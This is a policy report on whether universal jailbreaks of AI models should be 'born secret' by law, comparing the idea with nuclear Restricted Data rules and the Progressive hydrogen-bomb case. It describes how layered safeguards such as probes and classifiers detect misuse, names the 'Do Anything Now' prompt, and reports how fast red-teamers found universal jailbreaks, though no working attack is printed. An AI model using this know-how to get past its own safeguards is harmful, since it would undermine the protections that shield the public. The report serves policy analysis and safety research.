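# Should Universal Jailbreaks of AI Models Be Secret by Law from the Moment They Are Found?

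## What a universal jailbreak is and what automatic secrecy would mean

A universal jailbreak is an input or technique that reliably gets past an AI model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Someone who has one can get a commercial chatbot to help with things it should refuse, such as making malware or a chemical weapon, without finding a new trick for each request. Researchers look for these flaws so that developers can fix them, but attackers want them too. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point to Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks and to reports that the militant group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

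The US Atomic Energy Act makes certain information about nuclear weapons, known as Restricted Data, secret from the moment anyone creates it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A parallel rule for AI would make a universal jailbreak secret by law as soon as someone found it, whether or not that person worked for a developer or a government. The idea became more plausible in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on a new AI model, Claude Fable 5, after learning of a reported jailbreak.

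### Safeguards and how a jailbreak gets past them

A language model trained only to be helpful will answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that stop the model from giving dangerous help. The most basic is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline such requests.

Other safeguards sit around the model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it runs and block the reply when the request or the answer looks dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the technical report released with the model, describes two stages for hacking requests. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A separate language model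 then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is, the user on most interfaces gets an answer from an older and weaker Claude model.

These classifiers react to a conversation as it builds up. In one test the model tried to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after 27 turns on average. 10a Labs, one of the outside firms that attacked them at Anthropic's request, found that the safeguards detected risky keywords and also the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared.

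Anthropic also lists access controls and offline monitoring among its layers. Access controls determine who may use what. For example, the company gave a small number of vetted partners a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under a second name, Claude Mythos 5. Offline monitoring searches past use for patterns of misuse, so it can catch an attacker only after the model has answered.

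A jailbreak is an input or way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. It is often text that the user adds to a request, but Anthropic also counts purpose-built software and pipelines of several AI agents as jailbreaks. When a system has several layers of safeguards, beating one may achieve little, so people can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak of it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real one, and cites the model's classifiers and the testing done before its release.

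No developer expects to close every gap. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a safeguard that learns from examples only approximates the line between permitted and forbidden requests, so some inputs will always fall on the wrong side. Better training data improves the approximation but doesn't make it exact. The amount of work an attacker needs varies a great deal. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a defence that had withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (attacks by people whose job is to find weaknesses) without a universal jailbreak. Three months later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

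### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

In mid-2026 the AI industry had no agreed standard for grading jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a June 30 statement that accompanied the end of the export controls, describes the company's own scheme, which sorts them by breadth. The scheme depends on what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This leaves a buffer between the first requests the system refuses and the first that would do real damage, but it also means that users get needless refusals.

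A minor jailbreak gets a request past classifiers that should have stopped it, but the request lies inside the buffer or in the ambiguous zone just beyond it, so the answer is unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches past the buffer and unlocks one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate in severity because the attacker can do little else with them. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by that date as minor, including the one that set off the export order. The company was judging its own product, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reason to understate severity because a universal jailbreak by an outsider embarrasses them.

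Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes several steps. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak for one step has to find another for the next, while a universal jailbreak may work for every step and for later tasks too.

The number of universal jailbreaks found differs sharply from model to model. A public competition to break safeguards very similar to Fable 5's drew about 100,000 attempts by early June 2026, roughly 1,000 hours of effort by Anthropic's estimate. Contestants found no universal jailbreak and two that worked for a single task, though they could not run highly automated attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, reports that the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on that model and also found no universal jailbreak. By contrast, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in their disclosure article that one of them took part in research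 that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The number of jailbreaks covered by a secrecy rule could therefore range from almost none for one model to hundreds for another.

Definitions of "universal" also differ. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic judges universality by whether a jailbreak unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once. CNAS judges it by whether the same added text works for many different requests, even in unrelated domains. It gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the early days of ChatGPT that worked for hacking, weapons and prohibited sexual content. A technique that unblocked all hacking tasks and nothing in biology would be fully universal by the system card's definition, but CNAS would rank it below one that worked in several domains.

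A jailbreak that works across many subjects may also still fail on long tasks. When the UK institute tested Fable 5's safeguards against helping with hacking, it took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions. With about two more days of work, the testers extended the method to longer tasks, in which the model acts step by step with software tools, but it only sometimes got the model to take several harmful steps in a row. The testers could not reliably get the model to finish a long task before the system card was published.

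### What a rule could restrict

"Keep the jailbreak secret" can refer to four different things, and a law would have to say which of them it means.

The jailbreak string is the exact text that bypasses a model's safeguards. Anyone who obtains it can copy it, but it loses most of its value once the developer blocks it. Developers cannot do this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they cannot repair copies already in use.

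The string is one product of a general technique, which someone could use to produce many others. A technique can still work after any one string is fixed, and it may also work on other companies' models. CNAS treats openly publishing a technique and openly publishing a finished prompt as different degrees of spread. In a draft severity scale, Anthropic likewise scores how easily an attacker can obtain the "recipe" separately from the effort needed to turn it into an attack. A new string may also rely on an old technique. The researchers who found those tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public, so a ban on disclosing techniques would cover a good deal of existing literature.

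The harmful output is the instructions or code that the model produces once its safeguards fail. Repairing the model does not make this material safe, because working instructions for a weapon will still work. Some output might fall under existing law. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model which explained how to build a nuclear bomb could well be communicating Restricted Data.

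The last item is the fact that a jailbreak exists. This gives an attacker no method, although it does suggest that searching for one would succeed. Customers and regulators need to know it to judge how far they can trust a model. Developers already publish such facts. The system card for Fable 5 reported the UK institute's findings, including the kinds of request affected and how long the work took, but not the testers' method.

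Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose treating these objects differently. Confidentiality agreements would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a set period. Policymakers would learn that a jailbreak exists, and so would the public once disclosure is safe. Current agreements often don't make this distinction. The terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote from OpenAI's reward programme for biological jailbreaks cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

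### From voluntary silence to secrecy from creation

Restrictions on a finding also differ in who imposes them and whom they bind. The weakest is voluntary silence, in which the finder tells only the developer or no one, and can change that decision later.

A contract takes away that freedom, but only from people who sign it. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both require a non-disclosure agreement first. Anthropic forbids participants to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents. These agreements don't bind anyone else, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that many jailbreakers simply post what they find on X.

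Under a temporary embargo, the finder reports the flaw privately, those who can fix it get time to do so, and publication follows. Computer security calls this coordinated disclosure, and the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has brokered it between researchers and software companies since 1988. An embargo of a few months restricts the signer less than a permanent non-disclosure agreement does, but it ranks higher on the scale because a coordinating body can apply it to every affected company at once, and a legislature could extend it to people who had signed nothing. Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 already works roughly this way. Anyone may submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report the same flaw to other developers.

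Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technical information reach foreigners. They can also apply inside the country, since the law may treat releasing technology to a foreign national at home as an export. A rule about foreigners can therefore end up restricting everyone. The order of June 2026 restricted the model, not information about the jailbreak, but Anthropic cut off all its users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

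Classification by official decision goes further, because it can keep information from citizens as well as foreigners, but an official still has to act. Zhang and Henderson describe ordinary government secrets as "born in the open", meaning that the information is unclassified until someone acts to make it secret.

Under automatic secrecy, information is secret without an official having to decide to classify it. Zhang and Henderson explain that the nuclear rule makes information secret from the moment it is created, whether it comes from a government laboratory, a private company or an undergraduate working alone. Applied to AI, the rule would bind a hobbyist who got past a chatbot's safeguards at home, even before anyone in government knew about the finding. Sending the jailbreak to the developer would count as sharing a secret, so the law would have to explicitly allow it. Developers now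 run automated systems that attack their own models around the clock, so the rule would also cover jailbreaks that no person has read.

### The argument for automatic secrecy

The strongest rule is appealing because it applies from the moment a jailbreak is found, leaving no gap between discovery and restriction. Nobody can recall a jailbreak once it is public, and posting one on social media takes seconds, while an official decision takes days at best. But to justify such a law, a supporter has to establish five premises. This report first tests them against the history of nuclear secrecy and of controls on cryptography, and later sections test them against the evidence on AI.

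1. Publication would give many people dangerous help they could not otherwise get. Two quantities matter here. One is capability gain, how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The other is the number of people able to use it, which is larger for a text that anyone can paste than for a method that takes an expert several days.

2. The class can be described in advance, so that people know when they hold a member of it. An automatic rule sends no official to tell them. Its wording has to settle how many harmful requests a jailbreak must unlock, in how many domains, how reliably and on which models, in terms that a finder can apply alone.

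3. Secrecy would keep members of the class from attackers long enough to matter. Attackers can search for themselves, and independent rediscovery, in which someone finds the same flaw without access to the first finder's work, would end the protection early. How long is long enough depends on how fast the developer can repair the model.

4. Restriction would not slow finding and fixing by more than it gains. The people whom the rule would silence include many of those who discover the flaws, and a jailbreak that works on several companies' models needs a repair at each of them.

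5. An automatic rule is lawful and does better than narrower rules. The legal half turns on the US Constitution's protection of speech and on what existing statutes authorise. The comparative half sets secrecy from creation against everything lower on the scale. A supporter who proved the first four premises and failed on this one would still have a case for restricting some jailbreaks, by an embargo or an official order for instance, but no case for making them secret at birth.

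## How US law makes nuclear weapons information secret from creation

In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist describes the born-secret rule as unique to nuclear information. A proposal to apply the same rule to universal jailbreaks therefore has only one precedent. The nuclear rule grew out of wartime secrecy that physicists had begun on their own.

### Secrecy before the law

German chemists showed in December 1938 that neutrons could split the uranium atom, and physicists elsewhere soon realised that this might lead to a bomb. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, started asking colleagues not to publish their results, so that Nazi Germany would not learn of them. His first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a procedure in which a committee reviewed fission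 papers before publication and sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Authors would still get credit, because journals would eventually print the work with its original date. Quist stresses that the government neither urged the scientists to do this nor took part.

One of the papers they held back showed that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. Quist thinks the German effort might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

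But a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed the silence. Early in 1942 he looked through American and British journals and found nothing on nuclear fission, and the field's well-known physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret. The secrecy kept the methods from him, but he could tell from it that the Americans thought a bomb was worth pursuing. He wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build a uranium bomb without delay. That October the physicist Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet project.

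By then the US Army had taken over the American work as the Manhattan Project. Everything about the project was secret from the start, including its existence, and staff received only the information they needed for their own tasks. The day before the bombing of Hiroshima, at most about 20 officials had formal access to information from every part of the project.

After the bombing, officials had to decide what to release. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reproduces the tests they used for the Smyth Report, the official account of the project published in August 1945. A fact could pass one part of these tests if 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. This was an early attempt to estimate how soon others would rediscover a fact independently, making its secrecy pointless.

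The scientists who advised the Army on declassification doubted that secrecy would work for long. In November 1945 a committee that included J. Robert Oppenheimer accepted that there were probably good reasons to control information closely if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would weaken the country disastrously over perhaps twenty years. In August 1946 four senior reviewers wrote that facts of nature could not stay classified for long, and that trying to keep them classified for even a year or two did not serve the national welfare.

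### From "dissemination" to "control"

Congress had already passed a peacetime law by the time the four reviewers wrote. Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill on December 20, 1945, and its section headed "Dissemination of Information" divided nuclear knowledge into two kinds. Everyone would be free to share basic science, which covered theory and the results that people could achieve. A new Atomic Energy Commission could restrict the processes and techniques for achieving those results, but only within the limits of the Espionage Act.

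Almost four months of hearings and closed meetings changed the bill. In January and February 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop private individuals from passing on military information they had discovered themselves. In April, the senators gave up trying to draw a line between science and technique. They renamed the section "Control of Information" and made the common defence and security the "paramount objective" of the law. They put nearly all information about atomic energy into a new category called Restricted Data.

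They did not expect the secrets to last. In their report on the bill, they described them as matters of science and engineering that other nations "can and will discover", and predicted that the protection would weaken day by day. Many members of the House wanted even tighter control. House conservatives called the bill a liberal plot to hand the bomb to the Soviet Union, and a motion to send it back to committee failed by only nine votes. President Truman signed the bill on August 1, 1946.

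### What counts as Restricted Data

Congress replaced the Act in 1954 so that private companies could develop nuclear power, but it left the secrecy rule largely unchanged. The definition of Restricted Data starts with "all data concerning", which sets no condition about who produced the information, how much harm it could do or whether anyone has already published it. The information doesn't have to be a blueprint, because the Act defines the "design" of a weapon to include research data, and research to include theoretical analysis.

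The data must concern one of three subjects:

1. The "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The 1946 Act had not mentioned design.
2. The production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb.
3. The use of that material to produce energy, which brings in civilian power reactors.

The definition therefore covers much more than weapons. But each subject it covers is a recognisable field of physics or engineering, and people who work on uranium enrichment generally know they are doing so.

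Under the final clause, information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or formally removes it. Some removed information stays secret, because the Act lets officials transfer data on the military use of weapons to the ordinary system for defence secrets. For full release, the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires a finding that publication would not cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter because officials had to find that publication would not "adversely" affect security at all, which was hard to show for almost any technical fact. The Atomic Energy Commission made these decisions until Congress abolished it in the 1970s, and the Energy Department makes them now.

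K. E. Fields, general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in 1956 that once the Commission had removed an area from the Restricted Data category, new information in that area was no longer born classified. So information can become secret without any official acting, but researchers still depend on a long series of official decisions to know what they can discuss.

Congress nearly changed this system in 1954. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which drafted the new Act, considered letting Restricted Data status lapse after three years unless officials renewed it. It then replaced that clause with one that would have made information secret only if the Commission decided to classify it. After a second round of hearings, the committee dropped that clause too and returned to the 1946 rule.

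### What the Act forbids

Secrecy from creation does not make it a crime to think of the information. Quist raises the possibility that someone could produce Restricted Data and then lack the security clearance to keep it. But Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that no statute prohibits merely possessing the information, and the department had no power to require private citizens to submit their work for clearance.

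The main offence is disclosing the data to someone else. Section 2274 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully". The penalty depends on the person's state of mind. Someone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States, or to give a foreign nation an advantage, can go to prison for life. The 1954 Act originally allowed the death penalty for this.

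A person can also commit the offence without wanting to harm anyone. Clause (b) of the same section requires only "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. In 1941 the Supreme Court read nearly identical words in the Espionage Act broadly, holding that information could give a foreign nation an advantage without harming the United States. Under that reading, a scientist who publishes a useful discovery for good reasons could be at risk of prosecution.

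Other offences are narrower. Under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, acquiring the data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* covers past and present government employees, contractors and licensees, who face a fine of up to $12,500 for knowingly giving the data to an unauthorised person, even if they mean no harm.

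Section 2280 lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who is about to violate the Act. Such an order is a prior restraint, and the government obtained one in 1979 to keep *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. This power is only useful if officials learn of a planned violation in time, and the Act gives them no general way to learn what private citizens have discovered. It does require inventors to report discoveries useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy, unless they apply for a patent.

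### Ideas produced outside government

The definition leaves open whether "all data" includes the work of someone who has never held a government contract or seen a government document. Officials have long assumed it does. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover private work. He admitted the point could confuse laymen and suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to the Act. The Commission passed his letter to the Joint Committee, which took no action.

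The text of the Act gives some support to both sides. Its patent provisions allow for the possibility that a private inventor's application may contain Restricted Data, and another provision deals with information from foreign nuclear programmes. Both suggest that the category extends beyond the government's own files. But the rules on access are written as if the government holds the information and decides who may see it. The history doesn't settle the matter either, because although McMahon's committee had heard Patterson's warning about private discoveries, Congress never clearly debated whether to control them.

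For years the Commission could avoid the question. Companies that wanted its data signed contracts or access agreements that also required them to keep their own discoveries secret. Publishers were harder to control. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and, according to Quist, destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. But Bethe was a consultant to the Commission, so the case did not test the rule on someone with no official ties.

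A better test came in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium to separate out the form used in bombs. The Commission feared that cheap centrifuge plants, small enough to hide, would help more countries get nuclear weapons. But its staff pointed out that the existing controls would not cover a company that asked for no government data. In April 1961 the Commission changed its access rules so that they applied whether or not a company wanted such data. The Commission thus implied that private centrifuge research would itself produce Restricted Data.

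By 1963 officials worried that this was not enough, and they began drafting a regulation called Part 26. The 1964 draft stated explicitly that the definition covered information produced by anyone, including people who had never done government atomic work. Those people would need a permit to share their own findings.

In June 1965 Wayne Barrett, from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told the Commission that the department was not completely satisfied that the Act applied to private information at all. Barrett thought controlling private ideas was a drastic step and would have expected Congress to mention it specifically. In a draft letter that September, he reviewed the provisions the Commission relied on. He argued that the instruction to "control" the spread of Restricted Data stated a policy but granted no power. He also argued that the clearance rules named contractors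 and licensees, which suggested that the Commission could not control anyone else, and that its power to make rules protecting Restricted Data covered only data that people "received" through authorised activities.

Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit" but replied that Barrett had ignored the mood of 1946, when Congress wanted above all to protect the secret of the bomb. In 1966 the Justice Department agreed that the regulation would be adequate if the Commission removed its references to criminal penalties.

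After the Commission published the proposal in 1967, the atomic energy committee of the New York City Bar Association called the wording of the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights, and thought the regulation violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint on expression. Commission lawyers responded to complaints of vagueness by describing the restricted information more precisely, but their colleagues then complained that sharper definitions would leave loopholes. A revised proposal that December satisfied neither the bar association nor industry. In January 1969 the commissioners again sent the legal questions to outside experts, and they never issued Part 26.

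Later that year KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the Commission about its work on using lasers to set off nuclear fusion in small pellets of fuel. The same research could help in designing hydrogen bombs, so a private company was once again producing information that the Commission considered born classified. With no regulation to apply, the Commission went back to negotiating contracts that provided no money but bound companies to secrecy. It could also use its position to end research altogether. In the 1960s it asked four companies to stop their private centrifuge work, and all four complied, including one whose only business was centrifuges.

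Quist describes a 1998 Energy Department rule that let only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, "personally and in writing". The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for information about a laser process for separating isotopes. A regulation cannot change the Act, so in theory such information may be secret before anyone signs anything. In practice, the department chose to have a senior official decide each case, even in the one field where Congress had made secrecy automatic.

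### What the rule cost, and why officials kept it

In 1949 Enrico Fermi, who had worked on the wartime bomb, told Congress how secrecy affected his teaching. He was teaching a course in nuclear physics at the University of Chicago and wanted to include some background on atomic energy. He avoided the subject because he would have had to weigh every word and might have had to refuse to answer a student's question in front of the class. He suspected that less basic science was secret than people believed, but nobody knew exactly where the limit lay.

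Industry made similar complaints once it became interested in nuclear power. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a committee of New York lawyers, told Congress in 1953 that the Commission faced an "almost impossible burden" in proving that a release would do no harm. He wanted atomic data to be "born free" except in categories Congress specified, such as weapons, or where officials found a positive reason for secrecy. In 1956 a panel appointed to study peaceful uses of atomic energy also recommended limiting the born-classified rule to weapons. Fields replied for the Commission that the rule had not interfered with the Commission's duty to encourage peaceful uses.

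Witnesses the next year disagreed. V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, said that only a favoured few knew the current problems in reactor technology, so only they could think of solutions. He had noticed that classified reactor work produced relatively few patentable inventions, and he attributed this partly to secrecy and partly to the special patent rules for atomic energy. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, said that nobody outside the Commission's declassification office knew for certain what people were free to discuss, so researchers dared to publish only what they knew to be "stale".

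This testimony comes from people who wanted the law changed, and none of them measured how much research it had prevented. They were also talking mainly about reactors, and Ruebhausen, Kenyon and the 1956 panel all accepted strict secrecy for weapons. Their evidence most strongly supports the narrower claim that people who cannot tell where a restriction ends also avoid work that the law allows.

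In June 1980 the Energy Department still defended the rule, telling a House subcommittee in a letter that the born-classified concept was vital to national security "in an era of nuclear proliferation and terrorism". It argued that the danger from the spread of weapons information had become clearer in recent years, and that the Act had worked legally because courts had been willing to enforce it. This position had some logic, since a country that wants a bomb must solve many technical problems, and hiding the solutions can delay it by years.

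Secrecy was only one of the barriers to building a nuclear weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on inspections to keep nuclear material out of weapons and did not try to control information. Someone who obtained a bomb design would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, and a factory, while someone who obtains a working jailbreak string can try it immediately on any model it affects. A leaked string is therefore more urgent than a leaked design, at least until the developer blocks it.

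### Nuclear information from AI models

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information to show that the government needed to guard plutonium more carefully. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute under the Atomic Energy Act. That account may not be accurate, because if the design met the Act's definition of Restricted Data, it was restricted as soon as Phillips wrote it down, and no one needed to classify it. Quist's survey of disputes over private Restricted Data covers the *Scientific American* article, the centrifuge companies, a private fusion company and *The Progressive*, but does not mention Phillips.

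Representative Paul McCloskey, who took part in the 1980 congressional inquiry into the rule, described a similar case from 1978. He said a Harvard student, Dmitri Rotow, wrote a paper based on a weapons document from the public library at Los Alamos, and the Energy Department then classified the paper.

Zhang and Henderson expect AI models to raise the same problem as the models get better at physics. They think a court would probably treat a model's bomb-building instructions as Restricted Data even if the model had pieced them together from public sources. They rely on the 1979 ruling against *The Progressive*, which does not bind other courts. In that case, the government argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together before.

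They extend the argument to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. If the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, its weights might be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the secrets in them, though possibly only the part that holds the secrets would count. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what the model tells users, and in that case perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

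A prosecutor would still have to prove the state of mind that section 2274 requires, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own warnings could help. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. A developer that had issued such a warning might struggle to claim it had no reason to expect harm. But a general warning about future models is weaker evidence than the government had in 1979, when officials told the magazine's editors that their article contained Restricted Data.

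Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers how to test for this problem and at what point a model would pose it. They add that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, restricting information may be the wrong tool, and governments might do better to intervene at later stages.

Their argument applies to a model's answers and does not make the jailbreak that produced them Restricted Data. Text that gets a chatbot past its refusal training describes no weapon, no method of making plutonium and no reactor, so it concerns none of the Act's three subjects. If someone uses the jailbreak to obtain a bomb design, the design may be Restricted Data and passing it on may be a crime, but the jailbreak is still information about a language model. If the prompt itself contained nuclear secrets, the Act could cover those details.

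Because "concerning" is a broad word, a prosecutor might argue that a prompt useful only for nuclear questions concerns the design of weapons. That argument would be much harder for a universal jailbreak, which might work equally well for malware. Someone who supplied a jailbreak as part of a plan to give nuclear secrets to a foreign government might face a conspiracy charge, but the charge would depend on the plan, not on whether the jailbreak was legally secret. To make universal jailbreaks secret from creation, Congress would have to define a new category for them.

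## The Progressive case: a court stops a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb

In March 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, not to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, freelance journalist Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents. The government argued that his article still contained Restricted Data, because such information is secret even when a private citizen works it out. The order stood for six months, until a local newspaper printed much the same information and the government dropped its case.

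### How the article reached a judge

Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. In 1978 the magazine's editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, asked him to write about government secrecy. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing Energy Department officials. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall that he also questioned two of them. All four were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who reviewed his draft and later gave evidence supporting the magazine. Their book takes the magazine's side but also records their doubts about the article.

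The Energy Department received the draft without having to look for it. A graduate student reviewing it for the magazine gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the editors not to print the article, and when they refused, he sent it to the department. The editors then submitted it themselves and asked officials to check its accuracy. Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) dates the editors' submission to February 27.

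Officials phoned on March 1 to object. The next day they offered to help rewrite the restricted passages so that the rest could appear. On March 7 the lawyer for the magazine replied that the magazine would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued a day later. The local federal judge was a friend of the magazine and withdrew, so the case went to Warren in Milwaukee. On March 9 he issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked publication while both sides prepared their arguments.

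Much of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers got clearances to see it, but Morland and the editors refused to apply, because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could write. So they missed the closed hearings, and their lawyers could not tell them what happened there.

On March 26 Warren said he was ready to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that would last until a final ruling. But he first offered the two sides mediation, which the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. A panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a senior lawyer or retired judge would have ten days to help them agree on deletions. The two sides did not agree to mediate, and Warren granted the injunction. The Federation had also warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could one day raise the same conflict.

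### Warren's exception to the rule against prior restraint

US courts presume that a prior restraint violates the First Amendment, the Constitution's protection of speech and the press. Warren found an exception in *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 Supreme Court case about a state law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers. The Court struck down the law but remarked that nobody would question a wartime government's power to stop a newspaper from printing troop locations or the sailing dates of transport ships. Warren reasoned that a nuclear war could begin without warning, so publishing technical details of the hydrogen bomb was like publishing troop movements in wartime.

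The comparison is loose because an enemy who learns when a troopship sails can attack it on that voyage, but a country that learned how the hydrogen bomb works would still have to build one. The magazine printed excerpts from both sides' sworn statements in *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979). One of the government's witnesses noted that countries with the hydrogen bomb had needed two to nine years to develop it after their first fission explosion.

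Warren also had to consider the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The justices in the majority gave different reasons. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster such as a nuclear holocaust, and he did not accept claims that it "could" or "might" do harm as sufficient.

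Warren concluded that the government had shown grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. But in his more detailed findings he used the language Brennan had rejected, writing that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation move faster and "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed. Those findings support a claim about increased risk over a period of years, but they don't establish immediate damage.

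He gave three reasons for treating the Pentagon Papers differently. The Papers covered events three to twenty years old, while the bomb design was still in use. The government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment. In 1979, the government could point to a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act.

The claim about embarrassment is doubtful. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) quotes Justice Byron White, who voted to let the newspapers publish even though he was confident that disclosure would do "substantial damage to public interests".

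The statute gave Warren a stronger argument. White had left open whether the result would change if Congress passed an "express and appropriately limited" law authorising prior restraints, and the Act lets courts stop people who are about to violate it. The magazine's lawyers replied that the Act forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data but never mentions publishing it. In the New York Law Journal, the lawyer James Goodale pointed out that national security statutes typically distinguish publishing from communicating, and that the government had argued unsuccessfully in the Pentagon Papers case that they were the same.

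Warren answered this objection in one sentence, saying he was convinced that the words covered a magazine. His reading was sensible, since a law that stopped someone from mailing a bomb design to one embassy but let a magazine sell it to all of them would achieve little. Still, the Act's wording is hardly the express authorisation that White had asked for.

Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without the statute, because the harm was grave enough. He never discussed the born-secret rule by name, but the House committee thought he had arguably accepted it by holding that the Act was neither vague nor too broad.

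### Whether public facts can add up to a secret

The government claimed it could restrict information from public sources if someone combined it in a sufficiently dangerous way. The magazine responded by citing *United States v. Heine*, a case about a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry that he had compiled from magazines, trade catalogues and conversations with factory workers. In 1945 an appeals court held that the Espionage Act did not cover information anyone could lawfully collect. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts "all data" on its subjects, so *Heine* did not settle the question.

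Besides compilation, Warren relied on his finding that the article contained concepts missing from the public literature. He added that it took skill to recognise which public facts mattered. His example was G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Few of the millions of people who could see the photograph could have done the same.

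Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate and one of the country's leading weapons physicists, impressed Warren more than any other witness. Bethe said the draft, despite some technical errors, correctly described the essential design of a hydrogen bomb. He had not found its concepts in the public literature and did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. The defence cited, among other public sources, an article on the hydrogen bomb that Bethe had written in 1950.

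The defence scientists disagreed with him. Theodore Postol of Argonne argued that a competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the bomb. Another defence affidavit estimated that this would take hours, not years. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the government's Livermore laboratory, also supported the magazine. He knew how real hydrogen bombs worked and could challenge the official witnesses on technical grounds.

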